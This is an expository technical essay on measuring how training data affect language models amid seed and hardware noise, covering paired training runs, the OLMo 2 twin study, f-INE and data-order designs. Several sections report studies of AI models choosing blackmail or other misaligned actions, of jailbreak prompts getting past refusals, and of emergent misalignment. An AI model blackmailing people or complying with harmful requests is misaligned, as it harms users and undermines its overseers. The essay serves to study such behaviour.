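The value of pairing therefore depends almost entirely on ρ, which can't be determined from the design alone. Two runs with the same seed and nearly the same data often differ substantially.

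### Why identical runs come out different

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) explains how this affects training. A graphics processor (GPU) splits each operation among thousands of threads, and delays in fetching data from memory affect which finish first. The order of the additions can therefore vary, especially between different types of GPU. Some settings force a fixed order within one type, but they don't make two types produce the same result.

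Each error is tiny, but training can amplify it. According to *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), slightly changing a single weight early in training is enough to make two otherwise identical networks diverge.

Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, measured the result for small image classifiers. The standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.027 across runs with different seeds, and still 0.02 across runs with the same initial weights and the same data order. The implied correlation between same-seed runs is

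ρ = 1 − (0.02 / 0.027)² ≈ 0.45,

so the experiment above would take 35 pairs instead of 7.

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pretraining of a one-billion-parameter language model twice, with the same initial weights and data order. Any two of the three models, counting the original, were barely more similar in which prompts they refused than models with different seeds.

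Starting from a trained checkpoint should help. *The Butterfly Effect* reports that pretrained networks are orders of magnitude more stable than freshly initialized ones, although more pretraining made some language models less stable. Branching late also takes less compute, because both runs in a pair share the training before the branch. But if every pair branches from the same checkpoint, they all share the same early training. A hundred such pairs can give a precise estimate of an effect for that checkpoint, but they can't show whether it is the same for others, just as a hundred children of the same two parents can't show whether an effect is the same in other families.

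One can measure ρ by training each of several seeds twice on identical data and comparing the spread within seeds with the spread between them. The result is probably a best case, because replacing documents disturbs training far more than the rounding differences between identical reruns do, so real pairs may drift further apart.

### The OLMo 2 twin study

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) report the most careful pair of training runs so far in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They studied how much a single exposure to a document changes a model, and whether the change is large enough to reveal that the document was in the training data.

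They worked with the one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. AI2 pretrained it on 4 trillion tokens, then trained it on 50 billion tokens of selected, higher-quality text, a stage called midtraining. AI2 had released the checkpoint from just before midtraining and the results of midtraining, so the team had to do only one of the two training runs themselves. They reconstructed AI2's data order, which divides the text into about 12.2 million chunks, and replaced 24,081 of them (0.2%) with their own documents.

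Most of the documents were research papers from the preprint server arXiv, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The team sorted the documents into 7,814 pairs. The two documents in each pair were similar in length and source, and about equally hard for the starting checkpoint to predict. A coin flip decided which one went into the new run and which was left out.

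Let *L*(*d*) be the average log-probability per token that a model gives to document *d*. The document's gain is the difference between the new run and AI2's run,

*g*(*d*) = *L*_new(*d*) − *L*_AI2(*d*),

and the estimated effect of inclusion is the average difference in gain within the *N* pairs,

τ̂ = (1/*N*) Σ [*g*(inserted document) − *g*(held-out partner)].

The formula first subtracts between models, which removes most of the differences in how easy documents are to predict. It then subtracts between partners, which removes any effect of the new run that both partners share.

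The main analysis covers 4,832 pairs in which one document was inserted once and a search of the whole training corpus found no earlier exposure to either partner. A single exposure raised a document's log-probability by an estimated 0.0221 nats (natural-log units) per token, with a 95% interval of 0.0212 to 0.0229. This made each token about 2.2% more probable on average. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs. As a check, the team compared checkpoints saved during training and found that the effect was about zero until the model trained on the inserted document.

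The average effect is therefore beyond doubt, but the method is poor at identifying individual documents. Ranking documents by their gain gave an AUC of 0.767, where guessing would give 0.5. With a threshold strict enough to flag only 1% of the held-out documents, the method caught 3.8% of the inserted ones. If 0.2% of the documents tested had been in the training data, fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged at that threshold would have been in it.

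The two results are compatible because the effect varies widely between pairs of documents. The differences within pairs have a mean of 0.0221 and a standard deviation of 0.0309. Averaging over pairs reduces this variation, so 13 pairs are enough for an 80% chance of detecting that a model trained on a collection (one-sided test at the 5% level). These are pairs of documents within one pair of runs, not the pairs of runs in the earlier calculation. The variation also depends on the type of text. With a separate threshold for each source, the method detected 52% of StackExchange posts but only 5.5% of full-length arXiv papers, even though the average effects were similar.

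### Documents that moved without being inserted

The held-out partners gained too, by an average of 0.0243 nats per token, more than the effect of inclusion itself. The gain was largest for arXiv papers, at 0.0421, compared with 0.0107 for Wikipedia pages and 0.0066 for StackExchange posts. Papers also made up 90% of the inserted text. Training on several thousand extra papers apparently made the model better at predicting papers in general, which is a form of interference between documents.

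A researcher who looked only at the gains of the inserted documents would have put the effect at about twice its real size. A badly chosen comparison group is even worse, and adding more documents would not fix it. When Banaei and colleagues compared StackExchange posts with 13 arXiv papers that the model had never trained on, the test falsely flagged the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials.

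Some of the shift could also come from differences in hardware and implementation, as Banaei and colleagues acknowledge. They used 16 GPUs where AI2 used 256, and they implemented part of the model's computation differently. Two facts suggest that the data caused most of it. The shift was largest for the type of text that the team had added most of. And AI2 had released another midtraining run that used a different seed and 64 GPUs. On text that neither AI2 run had trained on, the two differed by only 0.0001 nats per token on average.

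### How well another seed works as the control

That other AI2 run also let the team test whether the control must be an exact twin. It started from the same checkpoint as the first and trained on the same data in a different order. With this run as the control instead of the twin, the estimated effect was again 0.0221. The AUC fell only from 0.767 to 0.745, and the number of document pairs needed to detect a collection rose from 13 to 14.

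This is because seed noise was small compared with the other sources of variance. For a typical document, the two AI2 runs differed by about 0.0075 nats per token. Both partners in a pair carry that noise, so it accounts for 2 × 0.0075² / 0.0309², or about 12%, of the variance within pairs. The rest comes mainly from the inserted text affecting some documents more than others, and an exact twin doesn't reduce that variation.

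By contrast, the checkpoint from before midtraining was a poor control and required 87 document pairs. It shares all of the new run's training up to midtraining but none of the 50 billion tokens that followed. For a control, training on the same data mattered far more than seeing it in the same order.

This is encouraging for anyone who can't reproduce a run exactly, but it doesn't show that seeds are unimportant. The two AI2 runs shared 4 trillion tokens of pretraining and differed only in the order of roughly the last 1%. The outcome measured, document likelihood, was also unusually insensitive to seed noise, because noise that raises the likelihood of some documents and lowers that of others averages out over thousands of them. A model has only one blackmail rate, so a shift caused by the seed doesn't average out, and using the same seed for both runs may help a good deal if the runs stay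 close.

### Repetition, timing and further training

Some of the papers appeared in the training data more than once, which makes it possible to test whether the effects of repeated exposures to a document add up, as those of copies of an allele do. For this outcome, the effect grew roughly in proportion to the number of copies, at least up to 32. It was 0.0232 nats per token for one copy, 0.0802 for four, 0.1593 for eight and 0.7258 for 32. Whether the same is true of a behavior such as blackmail is an open question.

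Documents inserted early in midtraining had about the same effect on the finished model as documents inserted late, because two opposite trends canceled. In the saved checkpoints, the average effect of documents inserted in the first 4,000 of the 23,852 training steps peaked at 0.0843, because the learning rate was still high, but only 21% of that effect remained at the end of training. For documents inserted after step 20,000, the average effect peaked at 0.0217, and 82% of it remained. With a different learning-rate schedule, the trends might not cancel.

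The team then put both models through AI2's full post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant, with the same data and seeds. On average, 89% of the effect remained, but the effects for individual pairs before and after post-training correlated at only 0.32. An attribution score that was perfectly accurate before post-training could therefore be a poor guide to which documents matter in the finished assistant, even if the total effect hardly changes.

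All these figures describe the joint effect of inserting thousands of documents. Adding one paper to an otherwise unchanged run might have a different effect, since here each paper was added with many others like it.

### Removing the evidence for a fact

Elazar and colleagues used observational data to estimate how word frequencies affect a model's factual answers, but they did not test their estimates by removing text and retraining. Nadkarni and colleagues, including Elazar, did this with newer models.

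They took early checkpoints of the one- and seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models and looked for facts that a model first answered correctly at the end of a stretch of training and still answered correctly much later. The facts were in the format "the capital city of France is Paris". They then replaced every document in that stretch that mentioned both the subject and the answer, and retrained the model from the start of the stretch. This changed between 0.5% and 4.7% of the documents.

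Accuracy on those facts fell, while accuracy on other facts hardly changed. This is good evidence that the removed documents had contributed to learning those facts. But accuracy on them was still 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer for the question type. It reached the baseline only when the team replaced every document that mentioned *either* the subject or the answer, which meant changing 17% to 44% of the documents.

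Text mentioning both terms could still explain more than a small part of what the model learned, because each stretch was just 150 or 500 steps long and the team left everything before it unchanged. A model could have partly learned a fact from earlier documents and needed only a little more training to get it right. It might also link the terms through a chain of documents, such as one connecting France to the Louvre and another connecting the Louvre to Paris. The more drastic replacement would break such chains, but it changes so much text that it is a much less specific test.

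The experiment also shows why the control has to be a rerun. In a second set of tests, which were multiple-choice, the team again chose questions that the model had just learned to answer, so the original checkpoint scored 100%. When they retrained on exactly the same data, accuracy was only 78% to 90%, because some of the original correct answers had been luck and hardware noise alone was enough to change them. A researcher who compared the altered run with the original checkpoint would have wrongly attributed a drop of 10 to 22 points to the missing documents. Nadkarni and colleagues avoided this error by retraining three to five times on both the original and the altered data and comparing the averages.

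### Sibling runs and misaligned choices

The experiments of Tice and colleagues, described at the start, measure something closer to the behavior in question. But their four main models differ in more than the selected data, because adding synthetic documents throughout pretraining also changed the data order. Each model was trained only once, and the paper's error bars, of one or two points, reflect only variation across eight wordings of the test questions.

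Tice and colleagues also trained models that allow a cleaner comparison. Some started from the ordinary model's checkpoint before midtraining and received synthetic documents only during midtraining. Others started from the finished ordinary model and trained on another billion tokens, half synthetic and half repeated from midtraining. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any post-training. Only the first set of questions had matching synthetic documents.

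| Synthetic documents | When added | Matched questions | Unmatched questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.7% | 39.6% |
| Misbehaving AIs | Throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% |
| Misbehaving AIs | Midtraining only | 67.2% | 59.8% |
| Misbehaving AIs | After midtraining | 73.5% | 67.9% |
| Well-behaved AIs | Throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% |
| Well-behaved AIs | Midtraining only | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| Well-behaved AIs | After midtraining | 0.9% | 0.6% |

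In the models that received the documents throughout training, text about misbehaving AIs had a small effect that didn't extend to the unmatched questions. But in the two later branches, which received a tenth of the synthetic text or less, misaligned choices on those questions rose by 20 and 28 points.

The best-matched pair in the table is the two models trained further after midtraining. They started from the same checkpoint and got the same amount of extra training, but differed in whether the AIs in the synthetic documents behaved badly or well. Their rates were 73.5% and 0.9%, respectively. Seed noise seems very unlikely to explain a gap that large. After identical post-training, the rates were 45.7% and 15.2%, still a gap of about 30 points.

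Smaller differences are much less certain. After post-training, the model that had trained on documents about misbehaving AIs throughout was less misaligned than the ordinary one (26.9% against 34.9%). The team suggests that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for post-training to target. That could be right, but the model's misalignment rate had also dropped sharply at the start of midtraining, while it was still training on these documents, and the team has no explanation for that drop. With one run and a reshuffled data order, we can't tell whether the reversal is real or the run was unusual. A few pairs of runs that differ only in the selected data would help a great deal.

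In a side experiment, the team added stories about admirable AIs, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, to the midtraining of models whose corpus they had already filtered. The stories reduced misaligned choices far less than the synthetic documents written around the test scenarios did. This is a reason to doubt that fiction is especially powerful, but it doesn't test the original claim about stories of hostile AIs. In the added stories, the AI was often a minor character and much of the text was about plot and scenery, whereas a hostile AI tends to be at the center of its story, and the stakes are usually high.

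### What the replacement documents add

Every substitution makes two changes to the training data, since it removes one document and adds another. Suppose that, relative to ordinary web text, stories about hostile AIs raise the blackmail rate by 2 percentage points and stories about kind AIs lower it by 4. If a developer replaces the hostile stories with the kind ones, the rate will fall by 6 points, but only 2 of those points come from removing the hostile stories.

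Genetic effects are also always relative to an alternative, although none of these papers draws the parallel. The effect of a G is measured against, say, an A. But the alternative allele occurs naturally, and everyone who studies the variant uses the same one. In model training, the experimenter picks the alternative, so two teams that remove the same stories can get different answers because they replaced them with different data.

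The most neutral replacement for removed text is ordinary text from the same corpus, but even this has side effects. Tice and colleagues replaced the documents their blocklist removed by resampling from the rest, so about 9% of the filtered model's pretraining text consisted of repeats. The repetition probably has little effect on misaligned choices, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of removing text about AI.

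The text removed to make room for new data can also affect a comparison. Banaei and colleagues discovered afterward that some of the ordinary chunks they had displaced contained the originals of Wikipedia pages that they were using, in edited form, as test documents. AI2's model had trained on those originals during midtraining and the new model hadn't. The problem affected only 49 documents, outside the main analysis.

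A more informative choice is a replacement that matches the original in everything except the feature of interest. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) does this for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model misbehave more generally. Almost every harmful dataset has a control with the same prompts, subject and format, and only the responses differ. The controls produced almost no misalignment, so fine-tuning on the subject or format was not the cause. (The runs are not exact siblings, since each has its own seed.)

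Without such matching, an effect of the text's amount or form can be mistaken for an effect of its content. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) compares two ways of teaching a model compassion, through documents about compassionate AIs and through example conversations. The document model trained on 5.12 million relevant tokens and the conversation model on 0.19 million, so any advantage of documents could come from having 27 times as much text. Formatting alone can also create a difference between groups. In one group of pairs, Banaei and colleagues inserted papers in LaTeX, a typesetting language, but used text extracted from PDFs for the held-out partners. AI2's model, which had trained on neither, could separate the two groups with an AUC of 0.84.

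The best replacement for hostile-AI stories depends on the question. Replacing them with random web text would measure their effect relative to average data. Keeping the stories but making the AI well-behaved would isolate the effect of the hostility. Making the villain human would test whether it matters that the villain is an AI, which is central to the claim that models learn what to expect of AIs from fiction. Nadkarni and colleagues made a similar edit when they swapped the gender of pronouns in documents that mention stereotyped professions. They changed less than 1% of the tokens, and the models' gender bias fell.

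### Testing the stories with pairs

Newer work on misalignment has only some of these features. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) compares several midtraining corpora. Each is meant to keep bad behavior learned in later reinforcement learning from spreading to other situations. Only one corpus worked under every seed of the later training, so an experiment with a single seed could have found that any of the others worked or that it failed. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varies the pretraining mixture directly and reports little effect on how widely misalignment spreads, but in an artificial setting with small models. The paper describes the same experiment with natural language as computationally prohibitive.

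Sixty-three full pretraining runs in each arm would take about 2.5 million H100 hours, at the compute Tice and colleagues used per run. Branching before midtraining would take far less compute, because that stage has one-eleventh of the tokens. Nine pairs would take about 33,000 hours, less than two full runs. The figure of nine assumes a correlation of 0.9 between paired runs. Nobody has measured that correlation for misaligned choices, so the first few runs should go toward measuring it.

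Such an experiment could establish whether adding or removing hostile-AI stories late in training changes a model's behavior. It could not fully test the claim that stories in the pretraining corpus caused the blackmail. Removing them from the last eleventh of the data leaves the other ten-elevenths untouched, and the facts that survived in the experiments of Nadkarni and colleagues show how little a late removal may accomplish. To remove the stories completely, a developer has to start from the beginning of pretraining. But small disturbances grow the most when they begin that early, so the correlation between paired runs is likely to be low and pairing may save little.

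## How much behavior varies with the random seed

If runs that share a seed still diverge, pairing them helps little, and a researcher has to train models with several seeds in each condition and compare the averages. The number of seeds needed depends on how much the outcome varies from seed to seed. Average loss varies very little, but specific behaviors can vary a great deal.

### What a seed sets

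A seed fixes the random choices a training program makes. These nearly always include the initial weights and the data order. In some experiments the seed also determines which documents go into the training set, for example when the set is a random sample from a larger pool.

Only the sampling of documents changes what a finished model has trained on. Two runs with different initial weights and data orders still train on the same documents if each gets through the whole corpus. In the notation *f*(*S*, ξ) = *F*(*S*) + ε(*S*, ξ), they differ in ξ but not in *S*. A hundred such runs give a good estimate of *F*(*S*) and of the spread around it. They provide no information about how a model trained without the hostile-AI stories would behave, because all hundred models trained on those stories.

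Identical twins are a fair genetic parallel. They have the same alleles, so the differences between them show how much a trait varies for other reasons. But a study that only compared each twin with their co-twin couldn't estimate the effect of any variant, since allele counts would never differ within a pair.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) varied both the data and the seed to study why fine-tuning on harmless data makes models comply with more unsafe requests. They kept the questions but replaced the answers with ones the base model had written, then trained models with five seeds on each version. Harmful compliance rose much less with the model's own answers, so the content or style of the original answers was mostly responsible for the increase. Training with five seeds on the original data alone could not have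 shown this, even if the results had agreed closely.

Random sampling of documents can add far more variation than the other two sources. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) describes agents trained by reinforcement learning on three independently drawn datasets, with eight training seeds for each. The choice of dataset accounted for up to 48% of the variance in results, and the training seed for at most 10%. With subsamples of a single dataset instead, the standard deviation on the hardest task fell from 0.36 to 0.18. None of the 24 runs on subsamples failed badly, compared with 3 of 10 runs on independent draws. "Five seeds" can therefore refer to very different amounts of variation, depending on what the seed controls. Researchers who record which documents each run drew can also estimate the documents' effects, since datamodels use the same random-subset design.

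### Loss and accuracy

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides a large public set of repeated pretraining runs. The team trained nine new models at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. With the original models, there are ten seeds per size and 50 runs in all, trained on the same corpus of 300 billion tokens. Each seed changed both the initial weights and the data order.

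Runs of the same size mostly learned at the same pace and reached similar accuracy. The exceptions were two of the 50 runs, both at the largest size, whose loss spiked during training and whose final accuracy was more than two standard deviations below average. Only ten runs were that size, so the failure rate among them was 20%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 56%. A developer who trained one such model on altered data and got a poor result could easily have blamed the data. Long before the two outliers' scores fell, their weights had begun to develop abnormally. But predicting the final score reliably took at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, so stopping bad runs early would save little compute.

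In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the randomness due to the initial weights from that due to the data order. They trained models of 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens, with five runs per condition. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both the weights and the order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the order did. This variation is small compared with the effect of model size. Their fitted curve gives a loss of about 3.6 for such a model and implies that doubling its size would lower the loss by about 0.09, more than ten times the seed noise.

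If the two sources were independent and simply added up, varying both should give a standard deviation of

√(0.0076² + 0.0072²) ≈ 0.0105.

The observed figure was 0.0082, lower than 0.0105, and either source alone produced about 90% of it. Kim and colleagues say this supports earlier findings that a small disturbance is enough to cause most of the variation, so a second one adds little. But five runs give a poor estimate of a standard deviation. The 95% interval is roughly 0.005 to 0.024, which is too wide to rank the three figures or to rule out 0.0105.

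Chang and colleagues provide better evidence for this explanation in their study of which prompts a model refuses. They retrained a one-billion-parameter model using the initial weights of one run and the data order of another, then did the reverse. Models that shared only their initial weights or only their data order were no more alike in their refusals than models that shared neither. Each estimated difference in correlation was −0.001, with a 95% interval of −0.008 to 0.006.

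Few developers can afford such measurements for large models. *Signal and Noise* (2025) defines seed noise and data-order noise separately, but proposes estimating noise from the last few checkpoints of a single run. This is a reasonable substitute when a benchmark score fluctuates from one checkpoint to the next, but it would miss a difference between runs that arises early in training and then persists.

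Some broad patterns in the effects of data also hold across seeds. In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) measured an example's influence by how far it moves the weights toward their final values. They analyzed 18 training runs, including some that varied only the initial weights or only the data order. Texts about literature were generally more influential early in training, and texts about science and technology later. These results are for whole categories of text, so they don't show that the same individual documents matter under every seed.

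### Particular behaviors

Two models can have the same average score and still give many different answers. In *PolyPythias*, models of the same size reached similar accuracy, but the agreement between their answers was only about 0.5 as measured by Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On questions with four equally common answers, a κ of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer 62.5% of the time.

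Chang and colleagues found a similar contrast in safety behavior. They pretrained models on 25 corpora with three seeds each, then gave every model the same safety training under two further seeds, for a total of 150 models. They measured how often each model failed to refuse harmful requests phrased to get past its safeguards. The corpus accounted for an estimated 49% of the variance in this rate, the pretraining run for 32%, and the safety-training seed for 19%.

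The corpus mattered much less for *which* prompts succeeded. Per-prompt success rates correlated at 0.984 between two models from the same pretraining run, 0.811 between models from different runs on the same corpus, and 0.779 between models from different corpora. So if one model refuses a prompt and another complies, a difference in their training data is a poor first guess at the reason.

Even the average rates were hard to compare using single models. One model's rate typically differed from the average for its corpus by 3.4 percentage points, about as much as the corpora differed from each other. Comparing one model from each of two corpora ranked the corpora in the wrong order 23% of the time.

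Nobody has measured how much the rate of misaligned choices in Tice and colleagues' experiments varies between seeds. If the standard deviation were also 3.4 points, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 3.4 × √2 ≈ 4.8 points. The rise from 45% to 51% with documents about misbehaving AIs would then be slightly more than one standard deviation, which could easily be noise. The fall to 31% with filtering would be almost three standard deviations. The fall to 9% with documents about well-behaved AIs would be more than seven, so seed noise would have to be several times larger than assumed here to explain it.

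Some skills are either present or absent, so the results form two clusters instead of spreading around an average. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took a model with half a billion parameters, reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, and continued training. They did this 80 times for each of several mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. When questions made up 5% of the data, most models had near-zero accuracy because they had not learned the multiple-choice format. At 10%, one cluster was still near zero and another was at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 models were around or above the guessing level. The two clusters also appeared when the team measured loss, so they were not caused by marking answers right or wrong.

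The extra questions mainly changed the probability that a run would learn the format. Blackmail could work the same way. Suppose 20% of runs without hostile-AI stories produce a model that blackmails, and 40% of runs with them do. A researcher would need about 80 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect. With one run per condition, the researcher would see the correct difference 32% of the time, the reverse 12% of the time, and no difference otherwise. Runs may split into two clusters less often in ordinary training, since resetting layers is a large disturbance. A model three times the size also learned the format consistently from the 10% mixture.

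Seeds also matter in fine-tuning. In the most extreme case Fraser and colleagues report, the same data and settings gave a harmful-compliance rate of 73% with one seed and 82% with another, although randomness in the models' responses may explain part of the gap. Still, fine-tuning substantially increased compliance in every case.

The direction of the effect was much less certain in *Why2Speak* (2026), which compares two reward schemes for reinforcement learning by measuring how much a model's behavior depends on its reasoning. Three runs that rewarded accuracy scored +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Three that rewarded faithful reasoning scored +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. Each of the six results was statistically significant within its own run, so a researcher with a single accuracy run could have reported a significant effect in either direction.

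Within-run tests and ordinary error bars describe only the uncertainty about one finished model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) recommends comparing every measured effect with the spread from rerunning the same training recipe. In that project, the variance between training runs was about twice the sampling variance, so an error bar covering both would be about √3, or 1.7, times as wide as one based on sampling alone.

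Research on emergent misalignment often doesn't report how much results vary with the seed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* covers 104 combinations of model and dataset with one seed each, and acknowledges that its uncertainty estimates leave out much of the variation between runs. This omission could matter, because *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models.

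### Data that change the spread

Mlodozeniec and colleagues call their approach distributional training data attribution, because it predicts how data change the whole distribution of outcomes over seeds. They define an example's influence as a difference between two distributions of outcomes, one over models trained with the example and one over models trained without it. If the chosen difference is between the means, this is the τ defined at the start. It can also be the difference between the variances, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For two normal distributions with means *m*₁ and *m*₂ and standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂, the version they use is

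*W* = √[(*m*₁ − *m*₂)² + (*s*₁ − *s*₂)²].

Suppose a model's blackmail rate has a mean of 45% and a standard deviation of 3 points across seeds, and adding a group of documents raises the standard deviation to 9 points without changing the mean. Then τ is zero and *W* is 6 points. If a developer won't release a model with a rate above 54%, the documents raise the probability that a training run exceeds this limit from about 0.1% to 16%. That increase would matter to a developer who trains only one model, even though the documents have no average effect.

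Mlodozeniec and colleagues demonstrate this with a small curve-fitting problem. Removing one point shifted the average prediction at a chosen location more than removing any other did. A different point had the largest Wasserstein influence. Removing it shifted the average only modestly but made predictions vary much more between retrained models. In another experiment, on a standard set of handwritten digits, they predicted which images' removal would reduce the variance between runs, and retraining confirmed the predictions.

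Researchers can estimate the effect of a training example without retraining for each candidate. They train a set of models on all the data, then calculate how far each model's final weights would have shifted if the example had counted for slightly less throughout training. They use these shifted models in place of retrained ones. In a test on predicting concrete strength, the shifted models were closer to the retrained models than the original models were, both in mean and in Wasserstein distance.

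This is encouraging, but the tests used small models, and each prediction is made by slightly adjusting a finished model. I expect such adjustments to work poorly when outcomes form two clusters and removing data might move a run from one to the other.

Variation between seeds also helps explain why attribution scores often agree poorly with leave-one-out retraining. If removing a document shifts the average by a hundredth of the standard deviation between seeds, detecting the shift takes about 160,000 runs per condition. A comparison based on a few retrained models would be almost entirely noise, even if the scores were accurate. Changes in spread can also take many runs to detect. If results are normally distributed, detecting a doubled standard deviation with 80% probability takes roughly 17 runs per condition, and detecting a 10% increase takes more than 800.

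### Influence as a hypothesis test

Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) argue in *f-INE* that there may be no single correct ranking of documents by influence when training is random. They imagine two suspect training examples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1%. Removing the second raises it by 1% with 10% probability and otherwise has no effect. The average gain is 0.1% in both cases.

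A developer who will retrain only once and wants a reliable gain should remove the first example. But a developer who can train 20 models and keep the best should remove the second, because there is an 88% chance that at least one model will get the 1% gain.

One definition of a training example's influence is based on how easily one can tell from a model's behavior whether the example was in its training data. A test for this concludes that a present example was absent with probability α, and that an absent example was present with probability β. A stricter test lowers α but raises β. The trade-off curve gives the lowest possible β for each α, and it describes how distinguishable models trained with the example are from models trained without it.

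The curves for the two examples can cross, so which example's removal is easier to detect can depend on α. Suppose accuracy also varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. If α is 0.1%, a test can detect the removal of the first example only 0.5% of the time, compared with 10% for the second. If α is 20%, it can detect the first removal 37% of the time and the second 28%.

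To get a single number, the team assumes that the curve has the shape produced by two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means that differ by μ. Then

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding point on the standard normal distribution. With μ = 0, the test is no better than guessing. At an α of 5%, it detects a removal 26% of the time if μ is 1 and 91% of the time if μ is 3. The sign of μ gives the direction of the effect. When outcomes really are normal with equal spread, the size of μ is the size of τ divided by the standard deviation between seeds. In the example at the start with five runs per condition, where the means were 45% and 43%, it would be about 0.8.

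The justification for the normal shape resembles the central limit theorem. Training consists of many similar steps, and the team proves that the trade-off curve for a long sequence of such steps approaches the normal one. Assuming this shape allows all examples to be ranked by μ, but it excludes cases like the second example, whose 10% chance of a large gain does not produce a normal curve. The two clusters that Zhao and colleagues found suggest that such cases occur in finished models.

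### Estimating influence from one run

Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of training runs with the example and hundreds without it. The f-INE algorithm uses one run of the main model instead, plus an auxiliary model:

1. Train the model on all the data and stop at regular intervals, such as after each pass through the data.
2. At each stop, compute the gradient of the loss on a test question. Compare it with the gradients of a random batch of training data plus the example under study, and then with those of a random batch without the example. The similarity between gradients approximates how much a training step on that batch would reduce the loss on the test question.
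3. Subtract the corresponding similarity from the auxiliary model, to reduce the correlation between successive measurements.
4. Collect the results into a "with" list and a "without" list. For each possible threshold between them, calculate α, β and μ, and keep the μ that is largest in magnitude.

This requires access to the model's weights throughout training. The gradient comparison is also only a first-order approximation and assumes plain gradient descent. Taking the largest of many noisy estimates tends to exaggerate μ.

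The most important assumption is that variation between the stages of one run can stand in for variation between runs. Successive stages share the same initial weights and early history, so comparing them can't show what would have happened in a run that diverged from the start. The main model also trains on the example throughout, so even the "without" list comes from a model that trained on it, and the algorithm has no data from the condition it is meant to estimate.

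Panda and colleagues tested f-INE by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on instructions that included 50 planted examples biased against a politician. f-INE ranked more than 60% of the planted examples in the top 20% of the training data by influence, compared with 44% for LESS, a method that averages gradient similarities. For one subtle example, the two lists had nearly the same average but one had a long tail, so f-INE gave it a high score and LESS did not. On mislabeled handwritten digits, f-INE did only about as well as an older averaging method.

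Relative to their average size, its scores also varied 64% less across three seeds than those of LESS. This consistency is useful for a developer deciding which data to remove before the next run, but it doesn't show that the scores are correct, since a score based only on a document's length would be perfectly consistent.

Some differences in scores between runs may be accurate. In one demonstration, existing methods gave an image a high score when it came early in training and a much lower one when it came later. That difference is an error if the score is meant to estimate τ, which averages over data orders. But if the image actually affected the two runs differently, scores meant to explain each finished model should differ too.

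## Randomization inside one training run

Most developers shuffle their data before training, so chance decides which documents a model trains on early and which late. Researchers can use this randomness, or add their own randomization, to estimate documents' effects from a single run. These designs need far less compute than retraining. Their main weakness is interference between documents, because all of them act on the same weights.

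### Data order as a randomized treatment

Halfway through a single pass over a shuffled corpus, a model has trained on a random half of the documents. A second run with a different shuffle has trained on a different random half. Comparing ten differently shuffled runs at their halfway points is therefore a small random-subset experiment like the one behind datamodels, and every finished model still trains on the whole corpus.

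By the halfway point, each document has appeared in about five of the ten runs. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of σ, the smallest effect that this comparison has an 80% chance of detecting is about

(1.96 + 0.84) × σ × √(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 1.8σ.

(With a *t*-test it is about 2σ.) If σ is 3.4 percentage points, as in Chang and colleagues' study of refusals, a document would have to change the refusal rate by about 6 points. It is hard to believe that any single document in a web-scale corpus has so large an effect.

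A large group of documents could have an effect of 6 points, but an ordinary shuffle would hide it. Suppose the corpus contains a million stories about hostile AIs. Halfway through training, each run will have trained on about 500,000 of them, give or take 500, so exposure differs too little between runs to reveal the effect.

The developer could instead use a single coin flip to put all the stories in either the first or second half of a run. The standard deviation of exposure is then a thousand times larger than if each story were shuffled separately. As with neighboring alleles, moving the stories together makes it easier to detect that the group matters but harder to tell which story is responsible. The developer should still spread the stories out within their half, because a million stories in a row might affect a model differently from the same stories mixed with other text.

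The comparison has to take place before the pass ends, because any difference that remains afterward reflects only early versus late exposure.

### A test that needs only the order

A random training order also lets a developer test whether one model descends from another. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) consider a developer who suspects that someone else's product is a fine-tuned copy of the developer's model. Models tend to give higher likelihoods to documents from late in training than to earlier ones, and a copy should inherit this pattern.

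The developer samples sequences from the training data, obtains the suspect model's log-likelihood for each, and computes the rank correlation between those likelihoods and the sequences' positions in training. Then the developer shuffles the positions at random *m* times and recomputes the correlation each time. If *b* of the shuffled correlations are at least as large as the real one, the *p*-value is

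*p* = (1 + *b*) / (*m* + 1).

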